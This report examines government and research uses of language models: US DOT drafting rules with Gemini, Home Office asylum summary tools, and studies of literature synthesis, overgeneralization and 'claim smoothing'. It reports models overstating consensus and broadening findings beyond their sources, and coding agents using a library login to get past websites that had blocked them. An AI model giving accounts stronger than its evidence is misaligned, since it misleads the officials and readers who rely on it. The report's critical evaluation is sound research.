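In January 2026, ProPublica reported that the US Department of Transportation planned to use Google's Gemini to write federal regulations. The department's rules cover matters such as aircraft safety and gas pipelines. According to meeting notes, its general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, wanted to go from an idea to a draft ready for White House review in 30 days, and said that Gemini should need no more than 20 minutes to produce a draft. He also said that they didn't "even need a very good rule" and that the aim was "good enough".

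At a demonstration in December 2025, a presenter told staff that Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work. He typed keywords on a topic that an audience member had suggested, and the model produced a document that looked like a notice of a proposed rule. One staff member recalled that it lacked the text that would go into the federal code.

According to staff, the model in the demonstration received keywords and no documents, so the demonstration did not test faithfulness to sources. A real rule has to fit existing statutes, regulations and court decisions, and the reasons given for it have to match the evidence. If the model drafts a rule without these sources, a reviewer has to find them before checking the draft, which could take much longer than 20 minutes. The presenter expected staff to catch any hallucinations, but the department had lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees since the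 start of Trump's second term, including more than 100 lawyers.

Researchers who spoke to ProPublica had mixed views, and some thought AI could save time as a closely supervised research assistant. Federal rules must be the product of reasoned decision-making, which creates a legal risk because an agency may struggle to explain reasons that a model wrote. Newhouse reported in *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (2026) that concern about this had spread beyond the department by July 2026. In August, former federal officials warned that courts could overturn government actions linked to AI, according to SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026).

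It is unclear how far the plan has progressed. A staff member told ProPublica in January that the department had already used AI to draft an aviation rule, which was unpublished at the time. The tests of Consult and of opinion summaries cannot show whether such a draft is sound, because they measure only whether a model reports what people wrote. A rule also has to be lawful and work in practice.

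### Using AI to apply policy

Officials also use language models when they apply policy to individuals. The Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, has two tools for asylum cases, both built on GPT-4o. In October 2026, Open Rights Group, which campaigns against the use of AI in immigration decisions, published *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, the findings of its six-month investigation of the tools. The report draws on ministers' answers to parliamentary questions and on freedom of information requests.

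The first tool summarizes a single document, the transcript of an applicant's interview. Its main risks are leaving out or distorting part of the applicant's account. The second answers caseworkers' questions using the Home Office's policy information about different countries, so it can draw on many documents. It can make the same errors, and can also cite the wrong document, rely on outdated guidance or hide a disagreement between sources. Testing the interview tool is therefore little help in judging the policy search tool.

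In the Home Office's pilot, 9% of the interview summaries were inaccurate or incomplete, and evaluators removed them from the trial. All asylum caseworkers have had access to the tool since April 2026. Open Rights Group reports that later spot checks found a higher error rate than the pilot, and that experts checked only 0.3% of the summaries produced between April and July. The group also found no quality checks on the text that the policy search generates.

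A sample of 0.3% can be enough to estimate an error rate if it is random and contains enough cases. If there were 10,000 summaries, for example, the experts would have checked 30. At the pilot's error rate, a sample that size would usually contain 0 to 6 faulty summaries, which is too wide a range to show whether the tool had become better or worse. Spot checks also don't correct errors in unsampled summaries, which the caseworker has to compare with the transcripts.

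Applicants are the people most likely to notice that a summary has changed their account, but Open Rights Group found that the Home Office does not tell them when it uses AI to summarize their case. Showing them the summary before the decision would give them a chance to correct it. This would work less well for the policy search, because an applicant may not know which guidance the model left out.

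## Research synthesis

A systematic review answers a research question from all the relevant studies, not only the ones its authors happen to know. Reviewers fix their method in advance, and the work can take from six months to more than a year. It has five steps:

| Step | What reviewers do | Does it merge sources? |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Look for every study that might be relevant. | No |
| Screening | Decide which studies meet the criteria. | Hardly, though reviewers have to notice when two papers report the same study. |
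| Extraction | Record the methods, participants and results of each study. | No |
| Analysis | Compare the results, judge their quality and, in a meta-analysis, pool them statistically. | Yes |
| Conclusion | State what the studies show together, and how certain it is. | Yes |

Most tests of language models on reviews cover a single step, usually screening. A high score on screening shows that a model can judge one document at a time, but it is weak evidence that the model can draw a faithful conclusion from fifty documents.

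### Finding and reading the studies

Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues (2026) followed the whole process in *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* and compared it with a review that people had already published. The review covers the Spanish plume, a weather pattern associated with severe storms in western Europe. It draws on 102 articles, of which 18 discuss the plume in depth and 84 mention it in passing.

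Five AI tools searched for articles containing the phrase "Spanish plume". The best tool found 42 of the 102 articles, and all five together found 57. Two coding agents searched with and without a university library login. With the login, OpenAI's Codex found 82 articles instead of 42, and Anthropic's Claude Code found 79 instead of 15. The login gave the agents access to subscriptions and got them past websites that had blocked them, so the test doesn't show how much each effect contributed.

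Next, Codex, Claude Code and NotebookLM (a Google tool that answers from uploaded documents) each built a database from all 102 articles, with one row per article. All 201 quotations that Codex and Claude Code supplied appeared word for word in the articles they cited. All three tools recognized the 18 in-depth articles, but they also classified 40% to 79% of the articles with only passing mentions as in-depth, which would make the body of evidence on the plume look much larger than it is.

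Shafqat, Patterson and Liss (2026), in *Knowledge Synthesis Review Framework*, found a similar pattern with a different kind of source set. They tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM on 244 research papers, industry reports, policy briefs and news items about AI and work. Two experts set the standard for each task. (What the framework calls "analysis" concerns one document at a time.)

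| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Screening | Claude Sonnet 4 was the most accurate, at 82.8%. GPT-5 found the most relevant documents, 91.8%, but let in more irrelevant ones. |
| Extraction | All four systems got over 90% of titles and publishers right. For authors and references, up to 40% of attempts were partly or wholly wrong. |
| Analysis | Summaries of methods and key findings scored about 4.0 out of 5, and summaries of future directions 2.9 to 3.5. |
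| Synthesis | The experts gave comments, and the paper reports no scores. |

In screening, Gemini (74.2%) and NotebookLM (73.8%) did about as well as a system that included every document would have, because the experts kept 183 of the 244 (75%).

Shafqat and colleagues conclude that performance fell most in interpretation and in synthesis across sources. That is plausible, but their results can't establish it, because an accuracy of 83% can't be directly compared with a rating of 3 out of 5, and they give no score for synthesis. The experts noted that all four systems acknowledged contradictions between sources but gave too little attention to matters such as workers' well-being. The paper reports how often the experts agreed on screening (92% of documents) but not on analysis or synthesis.

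In their framework, Shafqat and colleagues propose giving each task to the system that does it best. They have not yet tested whether this produces a better review than using one system throughout.

### Accurate but not insightful

The Spanish plume study includes ratings for synthesis. Codex, Claude Code and NotebookLM each wrote a critical synthesis of the 102 articles on ten themes, such as the air's origin and points of agreement in the literature. The prompt required a source and page for every claim and prohibited calling anything a consensus unless the articles demonstrated one.

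Two of the study's co-authors, David Schultz and Alexandra Anderson-Frey, then rated the texts from 1 to 5 without knowing which tool had written each one. Schultz was the published review's lead author. Anderson-Frey, who studies severe storms, had no part in it.

| Tool | Accuracy: Schultz | Accuracy: Anderson-Frey | Insight: Schultz | Insight: Anderson-Frey | Usefulness: Schultz | Usefulness: Anderson-Frey |
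|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 4.3 | 3.6 | 4.2 | 2.5 | 4.4 | 2.3 |
| NotebookLM | 4.2 | 3.7 | 3.4 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 2.4 |
| Codex | 3.7 | 3.8 | 3.2 | 2.4 | 3.2 | 2.4 |

Both raters scored every tool higher for accuracy than for insight. For example, none of the tools recognized that Spain lies on the path of air coming from Africa, a point central to the debate about the plume's origin.

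All three tools overstated how far the literature agrees. NotebookLM even wrote of "absolute consensus", despite the rule in the prompt. The theme included a question about areas of agreement, which may have encouraged this, but a researcher would ask the same question.

One synthesis described the plume as a warm, moist layer. Several of the articles do too, but the 1968 paper that first explained the mechanism defined the plume as warm, dry air above a moist layer. The synthesis's description would pass a check for support because it has real sources. The synthesis fails on disclosure of conflict because the articles disagree and it gives only one version, an omission that took an expert to notice.

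The low scores for insight may partly reflect the prompt, whose rules favored cautious responses by penalizing unsupported statements without rewarding justified interpretations. The prompt also made the task easier, because four of its ten themes came from problems that the published review had raised, and the tools did not have to identify those problems themselves.

The ratings are rough. Schultz and Anderson-Frey gave the same score only 24% of the time. Schultz scored 0.94 points higher on average, even though he was comparing the tools' work with a review he had led, which could have made him too strict. Each tool wrote one synthesis on one topic, so chance could explain the differences between them. The raters also saw no synthesis written by a person from the same prompt, so it is unclear whether 2.5 for insight is a poor score or the score Anderson-Frey would give most reviews.

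### Conclusions with and without the studies

The conclusion of a published meta-analysis can also serve as a reference answer for judging a synthesis. *MedMeta* (Ha, Favre and Portet, 2026) collects 81 medical meta-analyses based on 2,250 studies. Models wrote a conclusion for each meta-analysis, and three judge models scored from 0 to 5 how well it matched the published one. A score of 3 means that the main findings match but details are missing.

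The models worked under several conditions. In the first, they saw only the title of the meta-analysis. In the second, they broke the title into questions, answered them from memory and revised the result. In the third, they received the abstracts of all the studies behind the meta-analysis, usually about eleven. In the fourth, they received these abstracts after a language model had rewritten them to report the opposite findings.

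| Model | Title only | Title, with reasoning | All abstracts | Reversed abstracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.10 | 2.90 | 3.16 | 1.01 |
| o4-mini | 2.00 | 2.70 | 2.79 | 1.19 |
| MedGemma 27B | 1.80 | 2.17 | 2.72 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3 8B | 1.70 | 2.27 | 2.72 | 1.03 |
| Gemma 27B | 1.60 | 1.77 | 2.58 | 0.98 |

The highest score in the study, 3.17, came from Gemini 2.5 Flash when it had to find the abstracts itself in a collection of 25,000. Every model scored higher with the abstracts than from memory, but Gemini gained only about a quarter of a point. A model can therefore write a fairly good conclusion without reading any of the studies, so a good conclusion does not prove that the model synthesized them.

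The test may have favored Gemini. Ha and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash to select only meta-analyses whose conclusions the abstracts could support, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was one of the three judges. The judges' scores did correlate with those of nine human annotators (0.65 to 0.81), but the annotators had only about two years' experience each.

When the abstracts reported the opposite of the truth, every model repeated the false findings. Ha and colleagues conclude that the models cannot identify and reject incorrect evidence. But the models were prompted to rely strictly on the abstracts and add no outside knowledge, so they were following instructions when they produced conclusions that were faithful to the sources but medically false.

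This condition also doesn't show how models handle studies that contradict each other, because every abstract was reversed in the same way. The only contradiction was with what the models might have remembered. Polzak and colleagues' experiment with Cochrane reviews comes closer to testing this. In that experiment, models did much worse when no single study pointed to the experts' conclusion.

The reversed conclusions are still useful for testing metrics. BERTScore, which compares texts by their embeddings, gave Gemini's conclusions 0.855 when the abstracts were correct and 0.845 when they were reversed, so a researcher who relied on it would hardly notice that the conclusions now claimed the opposite.

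### From the patients studied to patients in general

Many errors in research summaries are less obvious than a reversed finding. In one trial, weekly doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3 70B's summary called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients. The summary omits the dose, the 26 weeks and the comparison with a placebo, and presents the result of one trial as generally true.

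This is an omission, but an unusual one. Leaving out a whole claim makes a text weaker. A reader who accepts that a drug lowered blood sugar and caused nausea must also accept that it lowered blood sugar, so the shorter statement has support. Leaving out a qualifier makes a claim stronger. If $P(x)$ means that a person has diabetes, $Q(x)$ that the person is young, and $R(x)$ that the drug helps, then

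$$A \wedge B \models A, \qquad \text{but} \qquad \forall x\,(P(x) \wedge Q(x) \to R(x)) \;\not\models\; \forall x\,(P(x) \to R(x)).$$

A drug that helps every young person with diabetes may not help everyone with diabetes. The broader claim is therefore unsupported, even though the model invented nothing and may have taken every word from the source. A coverage check can easily miss the error because the result does appear in the summary, and a lenient judge may accept the broader version as a reasonable implication.

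Merging several studies makes it easier to overgeneralize. If a diabetes drug worked in one trial on teenagers and another on people over 60, the shortest sentence that seems to cover both is "the drug works in people with diabetes". Even together, the trials don't entail that.

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, measured how often this happens in summaries of single papers. They compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts and looked for three changes:

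- A result about a specific group or number of people becomes a statement about a whole category.
- A result in the past tense moves to the present tense ("did not increase" becomes "does not increase").
- A description becomes a recommendation.

Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 already contained a broad conclusion of one of these kinds. The table shows how many more of the summaries did, with a plain prompt and with one that told the model not to introduce inaccuracies:

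| Model | Plain prompt | Accuracy prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +69 | +73 |
| ChatGPT-4o | +45 | +60 |
| DeepSeek | +26 | +67 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | +11 | +4 |

Asking for accuracy made overgeneralization worse for every model except Claude. Peters and Chin-Yee do not know why, but they suggest that models may learn to generalize in training because the people who rate their answers prefer confident, widely applicable ones. *Generics in science communication* (2026) offers a related explanation. In its survey, language models rated sweeping scientific statements more highly than laypeople and scientists did, and ChatGPT-5 preferred them for reporting research, while people clearly did not.

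Peters and Chin-Yee also compared models' summaries of 100 full medical articles with expert summaries from *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. They report that the models' summaries were nearly five times as likely to contain a broad conclusion, but that figure is a ratio of odds, not of probabilities. If 40% of the human summaries contained one, for instance, about 76% of the models' summaries would, which is still a large difference. The digest's writers are experts addressing other experts, so they may be more careful than, say, a university press office.

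The test counts changes in wording, some of which do little harm. For example, one study found that coffee did not significantly increase extra heartbeats, and many scientists would report this in the present tense, writing that coffee "does not significantly increase" them. Peters and Chin-Yee also did not assess whether the evidence justified a broader claim, so the rates are best read as how often models broaden a conclusion, with or without good reason.

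### Do newer models still do it?

No study has repeated the experiment of Peters and Chin-Yee on the models of late 2026. The closest is Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, which has the advantage of testing reports based on many sources. The paper defines "smoothing" as drawing a conclusion from several sources that is stronger or broader than they justify. It measures smoothing in five steps:

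1. A model extracts the main conclusions from a report.
2. For each conclusion, one agent searches all the cited documents for evidence in favor, and a second agent looks for evidence that contradicts or limits it.
3. A model lists the aspects of the conclusion that the documents discuss, such as cost or performance.
4. It sorts the evidence by aspect, so that findings on the same point stand side by side.
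5. A judge model scores the conclusion from 1 (no smoothing) to 5 (fundamentally misleading).

The second agent is what sets this apart from an ordinary citation check, which stops once it finds support. These are the results for five of the seven systems on the largest of the four sets of questions:

| System | Score of 3 or more (material smoothing) | Score of 4 or more (severe) |
|---|---|---|
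| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.4% | 2.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 28.9% | 3.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 51.5% | 3.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59.5% | 6.2% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 93.4% | 35.3% |

The problem persists, though severe cases are fairly rare for the GPT and Claude models. They are more common for the other two systems, the open research agents QUEST and DR Tulu, occurring in 7% to 23% of conclusions depending on the question set. Claude models overgeneralized least in the 2025 study, but here they smoothed about twice as many conclusions as the two GPT models. The tests differ too much to show that Claude has become worse, but the advice to prefer one company's models for this reason seems doubtful.

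Besides widening the scope of a result, the systems described open questions as settled, with phrases such as "definitively proves". They also combined findings that nobody had tested together, an error that is possible only in a text that merges sources. One report presented three techniques that each make a model cheaper to run as a package that "ensures" low costs. The sources supported each part, but none included a test of all three together, and the techniques could interfere with each other.

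The exact percentages are uncertain. Two people scored 73 of the conclusions, and the first person gave 3 or more to only 62% of those that the judge had marked 3 or more. The two people gave the same score 58% of the time. There were also no reports by human experts for comparison.

One cause appears to be that the agents don't read what they cite. GPT-5.6 Luna opened 19% of the documents it cited and Claude Sonnet 5 opened 2%, relying otherwise on search results. A snippet is likely to contain the headline finding and leave out the limitations. Singha Roy and colleagues therefore gave both models the full text of the documents, added instructions to match claims to the evidence, or did both. The table shows the share of conclusions with material smoothing:

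| Condition | GPT-5.6 Luna | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 29.4% | 60.9% |
| Web search and instructions | 25.7% | 44.2% |
| Full documents | 23.4% | 50.7% |
| Full documents and instructions | 12.1% | 25.1% |

Together, the two changes removed more than half of the smoothing. This result is more encouraging than that of the 2025 accuracy prompt, which backfired. The difference could be due to the newer instructions, which address the strength of claims where the older prompt only warned against inaccuracy, or to the newer models. The improved reports mostly kept their main points and added the missing conditions, which made them 30% to 40% longer.

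The evidence that the two agents gather can also help revise a draft. When Luna and Sonnet 5 used it to rewrite their reports, their scores on an independent expert checklist rose by 4.4 and 12.0 points, respectively. When they used the full documents instead, their scores rose by 4.1 and 9.7 points, and they had to read five to ten times as much text.

### When experts prefer the machine's answer

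Language models do better in other comparisons. *OpenScholar* (Asai, He and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature* in February 2026) introduced an open system for answering questions from the scientific literature. The system searches 45 million open-access papers, writes an answer with citations, and checks and revises its draft.

According to Times Higher Education's *New chatbot ‘outperforms PhDs on literature reviews’* (2026), experts in computer science, physics, neuroscience and biomedicine compared OpenScholar's answers with those of PhD students and postdocs. Nature Asia (2026) reports that the experts found OpenScholar's answers more helpful about 50% to 70% of the time, where 50% is a tie and 70% a clear win. Each answer cost less than a cent. UW-Madison Data Science's *OpenScholar* lists 16 expert raters and describes the system's citations as no less accurate than the experts'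 own. However, Asai and colleagues state that such systems cannot fully automate the synthesis of scientific literature.

Other studies besides OpenScholar report positive results. Al Kalbani and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-4, given a structured series of prompts, wrote a literature review comparable to those written by people. They also cite a survey of 37 studies on systematic reviews in health research, whose authors judged language models promising in 54% of cases and unpromising in 22%. In their own test, the lead author of the published review rated Claude Code's synthesis 4.4 out of 5 for usefulness. Codex and Claude Code also proposed future research similar to what that review recommended. In DeYoung and colleagues' Cochrane experiments, GPT-4's conclusions matched the pooled results about as well as the experts' did.

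These findings are compatible with the negative ones because the studies tested different tasks. OpenScholar answers a question that someone has already posed, which requires finding the right papers and reporting them accurately. The Spanish plume synthesis also required judging a whole literature, including its errors. Models seem closer to expert level on the first kind of task.

Access to sources matters at least as much. OpenScholar can search a large collection without paywalls. The coding agents in the Spanish plume study found two to five times as many articles once they had a library login, and agents that read whole documents smoothed fewer claims. A poor review by a tool that saw only snippets is weak evidence of what the same model could write from the full texts.

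The result also depends on what the raters look at. An expert comparing two answers can see which one covers more ground and is easier to follow, but usually has to open the paper to notice that a finding applied only to patients under 18. *On the Use of Large Language Models for Qualitative Synthesis* (2025) points out that checking a synthesis is laborious, whether a person or a model wrote it, and that people are poorly equipped to judge a model's text because they naturally try to make sense of it. An answer can therefore be rated more helpful and still contain the overgeneralizations that Peters and Chin-Yee counted. None of the comparisons that favored the models checked for these.

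The effect of model generation is the hardest to isolate. Peters and Chin-Yee found that most newer models overgeneralized more than older ones, and Singha Roy and colleagues found large differences between models of the same generation. But no study reviewed here gave several generations the same set of papers to merge. Researchers could do this by repeating the Spanish plume study, since its prompts and results are public. They would also need raters to score an expert's synthesis of the same 102 articles without knowing who wrote it.
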